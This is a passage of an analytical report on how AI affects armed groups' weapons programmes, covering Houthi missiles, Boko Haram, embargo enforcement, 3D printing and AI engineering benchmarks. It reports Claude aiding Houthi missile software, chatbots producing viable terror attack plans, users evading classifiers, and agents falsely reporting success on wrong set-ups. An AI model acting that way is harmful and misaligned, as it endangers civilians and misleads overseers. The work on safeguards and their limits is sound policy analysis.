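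Nothing since September shows that the cell's software has been used in combat. In October, Houthi missiles killed 13 people at Riyadh's main airport. Nawaf Obaid of King's College London told The National that the attackers had exploited a gap between two layers of Saudi air defence, not made a technological breakthrough.

Several specialists say hardware limits what the Houthis can build. Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, told AP that the Houthis have nowhere near the production or technical capability to build hypersonic missiles, which the United States is still testing. Wolf-Christian Paes, a former member of the UN panel of experts on Yemen, doubts they can make engines without help. In Arab News' *The supply chains and gaps in export controls*, he also calls solid rocket fuel a tricky problem, though he sees signs that they may have solved it. Obaid thinks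 "scale remains their weakness", but he expects them to master more advanced missiles eventually, with Iranian experts speeding up their progress.

Not all of these comments support the physical-limit argument, however. Obaid's point about Iranian experts implies that knowledge is still scarce, and Shiban says that expertise is what the Houthis need most from Iran. If he is right, they are short of the input that AI is best at supplying, even if guidance software is only a small part of the expertise they need.

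Still, the Houthis could ask an Iranian engineer, so Claude may have only saved them some time and made them somewhat less dependent on Iran. AI could add much more to the software skills of a group with no sponsor to ask, but such a group is also the least likely to have a large missile to put the software in. Small drones are an exception, because almost anyone can buy the hardware.

Ball explained the cell's work differently, saying the Houthis probably want to rely less on Iranian shipments of weapons and components. AI could matter for this reason even if it never improves a missile. A sponsor that supplies engineers can withdraw them and has some influence over how its client uses the weapons. If an AI subscription can replace part of that help, the sponsor loses some of its influence, and outside governments gain less by pressuring the sponsor.

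Some evidence suggests the Yemeni cell was part of a wider effort. Mohammed al-Basha, who runs a risk consultancy in Washington, says the Houthis have used AI for drone and missile software as they developed their own manufacturing, according to Mint's *The Houthis are building an advanced missile with Chinese parts*. He said this after Anthropic's disclosure, though, so it may not be independent evidence.

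### A company reporting on its own product

Almost everything known about the cell comes from Anthropic, whose product it used. The company benefits if people believe that Claude can do the work of a missile engineering team, or that the company catches those who misuse it. JNS reported in September that Anthropic was preparing what would probably be the largest stock-market listing in history. The Argentine outlet Ámbito's *Anthropic asegura haber detectado intentos de usar su inteligencia artificial* (2026) described a debate that week over whether the company's warnings were genuine or a form of marketing. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) notes that such threat reports have become routine in the industry, and that Google described a misuse case of its own two days earlier.

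These interests are a reason for caution, but they would not all bias the account in the same direction. The disclosure shows that Claude helped people who were trying to build ballistic missiles, and that Anthropic stopped them only after they had test-fired a rocket. A firm that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would have chosen a case in which they worked sooner. Anthropic also included details that make the case less dramatic, such as the failed test, the actors' existing expertise and its own limited view of the wider programme.

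The bigger problem is that Anthropic could see only what the engineers typed and what Claude answered. It learned of the rocket test because the engineers later asked Claude about it, so it depends on their account of what happened. It could not see the workshop, the fuel or any work they did with other tools. Anthropic might have overestimated Claude's part in the programme because it saw that part in detail and little of the rest.

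Recovered hardware could provide an independent check. Anthropic notes that this is how governments, UN panels and private investigators have usually uncovered this kind of work. If investigators found a Houthi guidance computer with software that matched the cell's, they could confirm that the work had left the laboratory. Until then, there is good reason to believe that the cell existed and used Claude heavily, but much less basis for estimating how far Claude advanced its missiles.

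### What former Boko Haram members described

The best evidence that does not come from an AI company is about a different kind of group, Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 of its former members. They told her that both of its main factions had used AI since 2023 for weapons, planning, security and reviews of failed attacks. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, each faction set up a special unit to use the models. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up to commanders or to the unit.

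Members of one faction said foreign jihadists came to the camps and taught this skill in repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of which had 30 to 50 participants. This complicates Kempkey and colleagues' view that the skills spreading between conflicts do not yet involve AI, because the trainers were teaching people how to use it. These findings also weaken the argument by Glazzard and colleagues that relied on how little terrorists had used AI models.

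The study did not measure uplift, and Juelich does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members said AI gave them more effective weapons and let smaller units carry out better-coordinated attacks. These memories are hard to check without the conversations themselves, and some interviewees seem to have been too impressed to be reliable judges. One told Juelich, "We believe it knows everything", according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. In the biology trial, by contrast, people who had AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them. Still, 27 people from rival factions gave broadly similar accounts, and both factions kept paying for subscriptions and staffing their units for years, which they probably would not have done if they saw no benefit.

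Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews agree with his research. He thinks AI is a "force multiplier" that makes existing methods more effective and is less likely to lead to new weapons. That fits what is known about Boko Haram and the cell in Yemen, which were already experienced armed organisations and used AI to make better use of what they had.

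"Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told Juelich, according to the extract of her article in Homeland Security News Wire. She suggests that the same reasoning may explain why the Houthis turned to Claude Code. In the earlier cases, the main drawbacks of testing were the time and material it took and the risk to secrecy. Testing is also physically dangerous for people who handle improvised weapons, so advice that removes a few trials may keep the group's most experienced members alive and preserve their tacit knowledge.

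The interviews also show that AI use can spread further than is visible online. Until recently, most analysts judged jihadists' use of AI by the propaganda they published, and concluded that jihadists used it mainly for propaganda. Juelich had worked on the region for almost a decade before former members would talk to her about their use of AI. No comparable research exists for most other armed groups, so the lack of reports that they use AI is weak evidence that they don't.

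### Classifiers and open-weight models

After finding these cases, Anthropic introduced new classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block those that appear to concern weapons development or high-yield explosives. Its researchers expect the classifiers to be imperfect because much of the engineering is dual-use. For example, the software that keeps an attack drone steady in wind also works in a drone that inspects bridges.

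The rarity of weapons work makes this worse. To use invented numbers, suppose that one in 100,000 requests about flight software comes from a weapons project, and that a classifier catches 95% of those requests but also wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. In 100,000 requests, it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and about one dangerous one. At those rates, a company that blocked every flagged request would mostly block hobbyists and drone firms. It would do better to look at who is asking and what they have asked over several weeks. Even this has limits, since eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team had done only ordinary freelance work.

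Users in several of these cases got around safeguards at least some of the time, and one operator in Anthropic's biology cases returned within days of being banned. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. A plan that looks viable may still fail, as the biology trials showed, but the models should have refused to write it.

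Even perfect classifiers would cover only the models that run on a developer's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban someone who runs it elsewhere, or notice when that person's rocket test fails. One of the Chinese actors in Anthropic's report, who was writing software to plan attacks on air defences, already ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and would still have had that model if Claude had refused every request.

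How much protection this leaves depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which varies a lot between tasks. Opus 5 did about 30 times as well as Kimi K3 at hitting a moving vehicle, which Kimi K3 hit only once in 60 launches. Opus 5 did only 1.4 times as well at dropping a load on a slowly moving target. The two performed about equally in a separate test in which models sorted people into categories from their social media posts. Open-weight models already seem good enough for some of this work, but a group would still gain a lot from a closed model on the harder parts.

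Anthropic has an interest in describing open-weight models as dangerous, because it competes with their makers and, in the same publication, supports limits on the supply of advanced chips to its authoritarian rivals. But its figures show that its own products are much better at weapons engineering than open-weight models. Its researchers expect the gap to close eventually. Until it does, classifiers can delay groups that depend on the best models, and governments can use the time to improve their defences against drones. Classifiers do little to stop a group that is content with software that only hits parked vehicles, or one that, like the cell in Yemen, has already saved the tools it needs.

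## The supply routes behind Houthi missiles, and how well cutting them works

Anthropic could close the accounts of the cell in northern Yemen, but it had no control over the motors, fuel and electronics that a missile also needs. Governments have tried to keep such goods from the Houthis since April 2015, when the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on them. Outsiders have documented the Houthis' missiles more thoroughly than those of any other non-state group, so if cutting supplies can hold back a weapons programme, the effect should be visible in their case.

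But the Houthis have ports and tax revenue as well as Iran's support, so a supply cut that fails against them might still work against a few dozen people.

### The seizure of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the National Resistance Forces, a Yemeni faction allied with the internationally recognised government, stopped a dhow (a traditional cargo boat) carrying more than 750 tons of munitions and equipment in the Red Sea. *Yemeni Partners Successfully Interdict Massive Iranian Weapons Shipment Bound for the Houthis* (2025), from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, calls it the faction's largest seizure of advanced Iranian weapons. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, lists at least six anti-ship cruise missiles, more than fifty seekers, dozens of parts for an anti-aircraft missile and more than a hundred drone engines in the cargo.

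The boat had sailed from Djibouti. According to the National Resistance Forces, its crew said they had made the same journey twelve times in the previous eighteen months. If so, one of the crew's thirteen voyages ended in capture, or about 8%. The rate for all smugglers is probably lower, because this figure comes from a boat that was caught.

A supplier who loses 8% of his shipments can make up for it by sending about 9% more, since 1/0.92 is 1.09. But if each voyage has an 8% chance of being stopped, the chance that patrols stop at least one of twelve is 1 − 0.92¹², or about 63%. Patrols that barely reduce the flow of weapons can therefore still give outsiders a good chance of learning what the shipments contain.

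### Labels and serial numbers

Investigators trace a part by reading its markings, asking the manufacturer who bought it, and following it from buyer to buyer until the records run out. Serial numbers can also link parts to each other. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* describes Houthi drones whose wings and fuselages had serial numbers that matched handwritten ones on the components inside. Some of the numbers were consecutive, which indicated that the drones came from a single production line and that someone outside the movement had supplied them.

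The same organisation, which documents weapons in conflict zones, examined more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea and published its findings in 2026 as *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*. The components belonged to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile. Coded labels showed which missile each part was for, apparently to guide assembly. The labels used Iranian names, such as "358" for an anti-aircraft missile that the Houthis call Saqr.

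The Jerusalem Post quotes the study's conclusion that the Houthis still rely on outside suppliers and seem to have limited industrial capacity for advanced missiles and drones. They need some technical skill to assemble the parts. In an interview for *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026), one of the study's authors calls the shipments "DIY kits". Toomey (2025), an analyst at a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, notes that the Houthis claimed to have shot down at least seven American drones with missiles they had made themselves. The anti-aircraft missiles on the dhow cast doubt on that claim.

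The components carried the marks of companies based in at least 16 countries and territories, including Iran, but the researchers could link only 5% to Iranian production. They conclude that Iran depends heavily on foreign technology. Some of the components were counterfeit, so a brand does not prove a part's origin. The 5% is also a share of the number of parts, so a plastic connector counts as much as a seeker. The age of the electronics is more telling. Some were less than two years old, so the buyers were still getting new parts despite the sanctions.

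### Made in Yemen, or only assembled there

The Century Foundation's study, published in early 2026, seems to contradict this. Its researchers carried out about 150 interviews and built a database of some 140 seizures. They found that the Houthis had gone from receiving finished weapons to overseeing their own arms industry. Components and raw materials made up about 35% of recorded seizures by 2020, but more than 80% of the items seized in 2024 and 2025. XCEPT, the British-funded research programme that supported the study, says the group now makes many of its systems inside Yemen.

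The contradiction arises partly because the researchers' database counts a missile that arrives in labelled pieces as "components", even though it is still an Iranian missile. The Century Foundation itself cites the June 2025 cargo as evidence that the Houthis can't yet make very complex weapons, and it found that all their advanced systems are of Iranian design.

Looking at each kind of weapon separately mostly removes the remaining differences. The table combines the Century Foundation's findings with an analysis reported by the Yemeni broadcaster Yemen Today.

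| Weapon | Work done in Yemen | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines and improvised bombs | Manufacture in very large numbers | Detonators and chemicals |
| Drones | Assembly, and manufacture of some parts | Engines and electronics, many of them ordinary commercial goods |
| Ballistic missiles | Bodies, fuel and explosives | Designs, guidance systems, fins and motors |
| Cruise missiles | Final assembly, perhaps some simple body parts | Nearly everything else, including jet engines and radar seekers |

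Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at the same think tank as Toomey, similarly told Iran International that the more complex the weapon, the more likely the Houthis are to need whole systems or parts from Tehran.

The experts' real disagreement is about ballistic missiles. Wolf-Christian Paes, the former UN arms expert, told Arab News in October 2026 that the Houthis now make longer-range missiles "with very little Iranian content", and could continue if Iran stopped supplying them. Paes contributed to the Century Foundation's study, which listed Iranian guidance systems and motors as essential, so he may be describing progress since then. But his phrase is ambiguous, because by Conflict Armament Research's count of components, Iran's own missiles also have very little Iranian content. The important question is who supplies the motors, and Paes himself doubts that the Houthis can make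 them unaided.

Seizures don't establish how the Houthis get their missile motors. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but patrols have captured only five motors for them, all on a dhow that the US Navy boarded off Somalia in January 2024 (CENTCOM, 2024). The motors for the larger solid-fuel missiles are heavy, bulky and hard to make, and nobody has intercepted one. Either the motors arrive by a route that outsiders haven't found, or the Houthis can make more of them than most experts believe.

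### Why rare parts are easier to control

Under export controls, a government publishes a list of sensitive goods, and a company must apply for a licence to sell them abroad. Officials then check the buyer and the stated use. Interdiction comes later, when navies, border guards or customs officers search cargo in transit. Tracing usually starts after a seizure or an attack, and licensing officials can use the results to decide which buyers to refuse in future.

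Cutting supply works best for goods with few makers and few legitimate buyers, such as fissile material. To use invented numbers, suppose a missile workshop needs 50 advanced seekers a year and the world makes 5,000. The workshop's orders are 1% of the market, and most of the other customers are armed forces. If the same workshop needs 4,000 small electric motors and the world makes 10 million, its share is 0.04%, and the other buyers include toy makers and farmers. An official checking motor sales would have far more orders to review and little reason to suspect any one of them.

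According to the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS, the UN's experts on Yemen say in their newest report that Houthi weapons contain batteries, sensors, satellite-navigation units and flight controllers that also have civilian uses. They say customs codes often don't distinguish between products by their technical properties. Trade statistics may show a suspicious rise in imports, but they can't prove that the goods had a military use or show who received them.

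Even honest manufacturers can lose track of such parts. Conflict Armament Research found that missiles fired in north-east Syria in 2021 and 2022 contained electromagnetic brakes from a company in the European Union. The stated use of the brakes was in medical vehicles. Export controls apparently did not cover some of the important commercial components in the missiles.

Paes also blames gaps between countries' export controls. Since 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement has coordinated many states' controls on arms and dual-use goods, but not every country takes part. Business Today's *How Chinese parts are helping Houthis build weapons inside Yemen*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports an American statement that more than 70% of the restricted dual-use items seized between January 2025 and April 2026 came from China. The Century Foundation puts China's share at 35%, but its figure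 covers all items seized between 2021 and 2025, including finished weapons.

The Security Council has been slow to deal with dual-use goods. In November 2025 it asked its panel of experts to report on the flow of dual-use components (United Nations record of the debate). On 12 November 2026 it added maritime-security expertise to the panel (Gulf News, *UN Security Council renews sanctions on Yemen's Houthis*). It also intends to decide by 11 January what states should do to stop listed items from reaching the Houthis (Arab News, *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*). By then the embargo will be more than eleven years old. A list could help with the less common parts, but one broad enough to cover every drone motor would obstruct ordinary trade with Yemen, a very poor country.

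### How states enforce the embargo

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) found widespread smuggling and very little follow-up. The Panel sent 87 official letters asking for information, and 55 were still unanswered when it finished. UN inspectors in Djibouti, who have no power to seize anything, found prohibited goods at least four times in a year, but nobody sent the Security Council's sanctions committee the reports its rules require. The Panel had no arms expert until after it had submitted the report, so its findings on smuggling and compliance are stronger than its account of the weapons.

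The Panel concluded that without proper enforcement by states the embargo "has made no significant dent in the capabilities of the Houthis", as quoted by the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute.

The Panel reports that land crossings, chiefly from Oman, are now the primary route, while the Century Foundation considers direct shipment from Iran by sea the busiest and most important. Oman told the Panel that it guards its border strictly. The Panel and the Century Foundation could both be partly right, because officials told the Century Foundation that small items such as guidance systems tend to come by land. Large loads, such as 750 tons of munitions, are clearly better suited to boats.

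Yemeni officials seized more goods in 2025, but this does not show that controls had improved much. Air strikes had damaged the main Houthi-held port, so shipping lines diverted cargo to government-held Aden. Ship calls there rose from 187 in the first half of 2024 to 265 in the first half of 2025, and tonnage rose by 38%. As a result, customs officers found some military goods that the senders had never expected them to see.

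The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Forces are Importing Drone Parts and Supplies from China* describes a cargo stopped in August 2025 that contained the equipment for a drone factory. This find was particularly valuable because seizing a machine tool deprives the Houthis of everything it would have made, whereas seizing an engine deprives them of only one drone. But a machine tool that gets through can keep producing after the route has closed.

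The Century Foundation's account suggests that enforcement works better when someone funds and sustains it. Yemeni officers think it worked best from 2018 to 2020, when forces in two neighbouring provinces warned each other about suspicious vehicles and made several major seizures. That cooperation ended when a political reshuffle replaced the officers who knew each other. After a truce in 2022, Saudi Arabia eased its restrictions on Houthi ports. Activity at known smuggling sites then rose and has stayed high since.

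The 2026 war with Iran was a harsher test. In March, bombs were falling on Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port where much of the smuggling begins. The Stimson Center reports that Yemeni forces stopped three vessels in less than 20 days, and that the third carried only copper wire and medicines. In September the Houthis claimed to have fired dozens of missiles and drones at a Saudi province in a single day, according to ETV Bharat's *Yemen Tells UN That Houthi Rebels' Moves On Key Strait Threaten Global* (2026). In October the Saudi-led coalition counted 20 attacks on Riyadh's main airport within the month. Under the weakest-link model, Houthi attacks should have dwindled as stocks ran down if Iranian parts were the limiting factor.

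This is some evidence for Paes's view that the Houthis can now manage without Iran, but stockpiles could also explain it. A group with several hundred missiles can keep firing for months after its last delivery. Outsiders don't know how many missiles the Houthis had stockpiled, or how soon Iranian shipments recovered.

Supply controls may also affect how well the missiles work, which a count of launches would not show. The UN experts counted 101 ballistic missiles fired at Israel in the year to July 2025, of which 38 failed, according to The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025). Improvised parts and rough assembly may have contributed, though nobody has published the causes of the failures. Investigators have noticed that weapons assembled in Yemen are cruder than those from Iran, and that workers there have welded some missile bodies from sections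 because whole ones are too hard to smuggle.

### An AI purchasing clerk

AI could weaken these controls by making buyers more efficient. The clearest case is the Moscow procurement manager in Anthropic's threat report, who used Claude for sourcing and paperwork. He was looking for German magnetic sensors, several thousand solar cells of the kind used on spacecraft, and oxygen equipment for aircrew. In reports to his director, he openly described the effort as a way around European export controls. He also combined Claude with other software to do clerical work, collecting prices and filling in purchasing records for about 40 items per tender.

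Anthropic could not confirm the final customer for every order or how many of the goods arrived. The case therefore shows that AI can do a sanctions evader's office work, but it doesn't show that AI helped him get anything he couldn't have got without it.

Finding a part and arranging its purchase usually accounts for a small part of the delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that a buyer spends two weeks on these tasks and then waits ten weeks for delivery. If AI cuts the first stage to one day, the total falls from 84 days to 71. The buyer might gain more by running many purchases at once, since each would take little of his time.

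The Houthis would probably gain less from AI than most groups, because Yemeni merchants have bought goods in the Chinese city of Guangzhou for decades and Houthi-linked buyers already use their contacts. A small group without such contacts could use a model to write in Chinese and compare catalogues. But it would still have to pay a seller and take delivery somewhere, and the seller of a controlled part would still need a licence. AI therefore helps most with buying the common parts that governments could hardly control anyway.

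Better software poses a more serious problem, because it can let builders replace a rare part with a common one. The rocket that the Yemeni cell worked on used the kind of computer found in phones as its flight computer. If AI-written software can make ordinary electronics accurate enough, builders will no longer need some of the specialised electronics that export controls were meant to deny them. They will still need a rocket motor or, for a cruise missile, a jet engine.

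### AI on the inspectors' side

AI companies can sometimes see evidence that inspectors cannot. Each of the Moscow buyer's requests looked like ordinary business, and a supplier or customs officer would have seen only one or two of them. Anthropic could read them all together, along with his explanations to his boss, before it banned his account. A buyer could avoid this scrutiny by switching to an open-weight model, which is probably good enough for clerical work.

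Recognising missile parts is another promising use of AI. The Century Foundation found that officials in Aden often lack the expertise to tell important weapon components from commercial goods. Business Today reported that the authorities seized the first of four suspicious containers in October 2025, but the inspection for the UN's experts took place only in July 2026. A model that compared photographs with a library of known missile parts could give customs officers a provisional answer the same day. It could also help investigators match markings, manufacturers and invoices across hundreds of components. The quality of the library might matter more than the quality of the model, and smugglers would find it hard to replicate the records of organisations that document captured parts.

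The Century Foundation also proposes an automated warning system that would combine ships' tracking signals with satellite and aerial images and flag vessels with a suspicious history. Its own researchers used similar data to list more than 160 possible transfers between ships. They spent a long time on one cluster off eastern Yemen before concluding that it was fuel smuggling unrelated to Houthi weapons. AI could sort through such transfers faster, but it would often still need information from people on the coast to tell fuel from missiles.

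However, better analysis does little if nobody is able or willing to stop suspicious ships, which is often the problem. Yemeni soldiers have gone as long as six months without pay, which makes them easier to bribe. Officers told the Century Foundation that they release shipments under pressure from tribal leaders whose help they need elsewhere. A former senior American officer told its researchers that governments must first decide to act, and that "someone has to board vessels". In September 2026 the Houthis captured the port of Mokha and several Red Sea islands, which will presumably make patrols there more difficult.

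AI will probably help buyers of common parts more than it helps inspectors in the next few years. A buyer can act on a model's suggestion at once, while an inspector needs a patrol boat, legal authority and a government that wants the search. For rare parts, AI could help buyers less than it helps those trying to stop them, because a manufacturer with few customers can use better tracing to decide whom to refuse.

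### What cutting supplies achieves

Supply controls have not prevented the Houthis from building a large arsenal. The Century Foundation estimates that the group has carried out more than 1,800 missile and drone strikes since the war began. The controls have probably made the most advanced missiles scarcer, though the Houthis' lack of skill and machinery has too.

There is little evidence that cutting supply routes delays the Houthis. During their campaign against shipping in 2024, they paused several times for between a week and eleven days. The Century Foundation thinks they very likely ran out of arms. But pauses this short could have many other causes, and if shortages did cause them, the shortages were brief.

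The burden that seizures impose is easier to demonstrate. The Century Foundation estimates that a typical seizure of small arms at sea costs Iran about $1 million, and both suppliers and smugglers have had to keep changing their routes. Iran has evidently been willing to pay, but a group that had to raise the money itself, or could afford only one shipment, would find the same loss much harder to bear.

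Seizures have been most useful as a source of information, without which outsiders would know much less about which missiles the Houthis have, who makes the parts and which claims of home production are false. Exposure mostly embarrasses the Houthis, who already fight openly and control territory, but a single intercepted seeker or rocket motor could lead the police to the workshop of a small group in hiding. A group willing to settle for small drones runs less of that risk, because it can use parts that millions of other people buy.

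## Whether printing, automated factories and robots loosen the physical limit

Supply controls rely on a group having to get parts from someone else. A 3D printer, which builds an object layer by layer from a computer file, weakens those controls because a group can download the file and make the part itself. If printers and robots could one day turn files into any part, the physical limit would depend largely on software. Guns are the best evidence of how far this has gone, because people have been printing them since 2013.

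### What printing replaced in a gun

The first well-known design for a printed gun was a plastic pistol that fired a single shot. A printer could make 15 of its 16 parts. *Technological Developments in Small Arms* (Nicolin, Domit and colleagues, 2026), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes how designs have improved since then. Many are now hybrids, in which the maker prints the frame and other parts but uses metal for the barrel and any other part that must withstand the pressure of a shot. Some of these weapons are as lethal as factory-made ones.

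The frame of a handgun, or the receiver of a rifle, usually carries the serial number, so authorities track that part. Printing it does more to evade a legal control than to solve an engineering problem. The maker still has to find or machine the metal parts and buy ammunition.

Desktop 3D printers now cost as little as a few hundred dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026) cites an industry estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but nobody knows how many of those were printed. UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) counts at least 52 incidents involving extremists and printed weapons between January 2017 and August 2025, but describes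 such weapons as still marginal to the illegal arms trade.

### Printed guns in Myanmar

Rebels in Myanmar were the first fighters to use printed guns in a war. After the army seized power in February 2021, the new resistance groups had volunteers but very few weapons. Young recruits with computing skills set up printers in apartment blocks and in the jungle, and enthusiasts abroad helped them troubleshoot online. The Diplomat's *The Impact of Technological Weapons in the Myanmar Conflict* (2025) counts at least 21 reported incidents involving printed guns up to July 2024. The army also captured two caches, of 60 and 30 guns.

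Myanmar's rebels seem to have treated 3D-printed guns as a stopgap. Primitivi (2024), in *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar*, writes that they used them to train recruits and to raid government posts, where they could capture factory-made rifles. They preferred the captured rifles for serious fighting. Plastic parts wear out, and according to The Diplomat, the quality of a printed gun depends heavily on its maker's skill, so the design file did not contain all the knowledge needed.

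Drones mattered far more to the war, and the rebels could print the frames. But they had to smuggle in motors and batteries from Thailand and China, according to GNET. By July 2025 the rebels were losing their lead in drones, which DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) attributes to both the army's jammers and supply problems.

Travis Veillon, a former US Marine who works in logistics, thinks analysts are too relaxed about this. His *From Filament to Firepower* (2026) argues that the best recent designs last for thousands of shots, and that armed groups are starting to treat even ammunition as an engineering problem rather than a fixed limit. If he is right, seizures and sanctions will gradually stop working against small arms. However, his evidence on ammunition comes mostly from what hobbyists have published, not from a force that supplied itself this way,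 and he says home production is still inconsistent and dangerous. He also wants governments to control primers and propellants, which makes sense only if those are still hard to replace.

AI had little to do with this, because the designs and the online helpers came first. A model could now do some of the helpers' work at any hour. That would probably mean fewer badly made guns, but plastic parts would still be weaker than steel ones.

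### Rocket engines from software

Industrial printers can print metal, and rocket engines are among the most demanding things people have made with them. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, has built a program called Noyron that turns performance requirements into a finished engine design. Unlike a chatbot, Noyron works from physics and engineering rules that people have put into it.

LEAP 71's first engine burned kerosene and produced about half a tonne of thrust. According to *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*, it worked at the first attempt, at a specialist site in Britain. Airborne Engineering, which owns the test stand, confirms the firing in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, the company later fired two methane engines of about two tonnes of thrust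 each, less than three weeks after setting their specifications. Comparable work often takes many months or years. In March 2026 Aspire Space (2026), a customer, announced that a Shanghai firm had printed an engine ten times as powerful, with a test firing planned for later in the year.

The three weeks do not include the time spent writing Noyron or working on earlier engines. LEAP 71 had tested several smaller kerosene engines over the previous twelve months, according to an article by Davies in the trade magazine TCT. Most of what the public knows about performance comes from LEAP 71 and its partners. Still, the firings happened, and they are good evidence that software can take over much of the design of a difficult part. They do not show that software could have solved China's problem with jet engines, because a rocket's combustion chamber, unlike a jet engine, has no spinning blades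 and does not have to run for thousands of hours.

Making and testing the engine is more expensive. An industrial metal printer commonly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the largest cost considerably more. The owner also needs suitable metal powder, trained operators, a way to check finished parts for internal flaws, and a safe place to fire the engine. Universities and medium-sized companies can afford this, and a well-funded small group might too. But fewer printers can make larger engines, and LEAP 71 relies on some of the largest metal printers in the world for its biggest designs.

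LEAP 71 did not need to own all of this equipment, because it could use another firm's test stand and have a large engine printed in Shanghai. A small legitimate company can therefore do much of this work with good software and enough money to hire other firms. A clandestine group could replicate the software more easily than the hiring, because every firm would have to accept the job and would be a possible witness.

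### Language models as mechanical engineers

In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) also tested whether general-purpose language models can design hardware. Simonds gave several models a simulator for large hobby rockets and asked them to design a cheap rocket that would reach a set altitude and land safely, and, in a second task, one that would come down near a chosen point. The models could see how each design had performed and try again. A person with several years' experience of university rocket competitions did the same tasks for comparison.

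The general models started well but improved more slowly than the person. Simonds then trained a small open-weight model on these two tasks by rewarding it for better scores, and it outperformed both the person and the general models. Later studies used current models and a wider range of parts.

| Test | AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket altitude, score out of 100 (2025) | 75.7 for the best general model, 80.0 for the trained small model | 76.6 for one experienced person |
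| Rocket landing, score out of 100 (2025) | 71.8 for the best general model, 95.6 for the trained small model | 91.6 for the same person |
| 46 mechanisms, from clamps to alarm clocks (October 2026) | At least one of four models solved 34 | None |
| Redesign of a medical stent (November 2026) | Strain measure cut by a third | A tenth, for an industrial optimisation program |

The small model needed about 3,000 simulated rockets to overtake the person, who had ten attempts. With real rockets, at one launch a day, the same practice would have taken more than eight years. So much practice is feasible only where an accurate simulator exists, as it does for hobby rockets. On several real flights, the simulator predicted the peak altitude to within 2%. The models also chose their motors from a list of commercial products, so the test did not cover making a motor, the part that the Houthis find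 hardest to make.

*Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 could design mechanisms. Each model received a plain request, such as one for a clamp that must close, hold an object and release it, and had three hours to design something that worked in simulation. Fable 5.1 did best but solved only 5 of the 15 hardest tasks. All four models were weakest on mechanisms whose parts have to grip, slide, lock or let go.

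When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a structured way to test its designs and find out why they failed, it solved 22 tasks instead of 8. Grok 4.6 solved 36 when it could try each task up to eight times and consult its earlier attempts. These results suggest that the models already had much of the necessary knowledge, and that a patient user with a good simulator could get more out of them than a single attempt shows. However, the simulations sometimes simplified the physics, for example by treating a pair of gears as a smooth link without teeth, so a design that passed might still jam when built.

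*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) reports that an agent redesigning a stent worked through about 1,650 design values using 15 simulations, for $19 in model fees. But a person still had to set up the simulation, because weaker models accepted wrong set-ups and then reported success. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026) describes a library of 33 engineering procedures for an AI agent, which is meant to reduce such errors by tying important numbers to explicit checks. Other researchers have built agents for the combustion chambers of liquid-fuelled rockets (*RocketAgent*, 2026) and for printed hobby rockets (*RocketSmith*, 2026).

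Almost all of this work was done on computers. It provides strong evidence that AI will soon do much of the routine design of mechanical parts, if it does not already, but much less evidence about whether someone with no workshop experience could make the parts, assemble them and diagnose faults. The closest evidence on that question is Active Site's biology trial, but models have improved since then and metal is easier to handle than living cells, so novices in a machine shop might well gain more from AI than the trial's participants did.

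### The industrial explosion

Printers and most factories still need people to run them. Some researchers expect that to change, and think industrial growth would then speed up enormously. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this the industrial explosion.

The argument is that the supply of workers limits growth, because factories and workers together can make more factories, but factories cannot make more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, this limit would disappear, and the growth rate would depend on how quickly machines could produce equipment worth as much as themselves. In an invented example, mines, factories and robots worth $100 produce $70 of additional equipment a year after repairs, and all of it goes straight back into production. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate, or 0.693/0.7, which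 is about one year. If they produce only $12 of equipment a year, doubling takes 0.693/0.12, or nearly six years.

The world's stock of robots also took six years to double most recently, according to *The industrial explosion*. The essay tentatively estimates that robots that could build more robots might double in about a year, with present physical technology and plenty of AI labour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast the American economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He also finds roughly annual doubling, and Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* says the result holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

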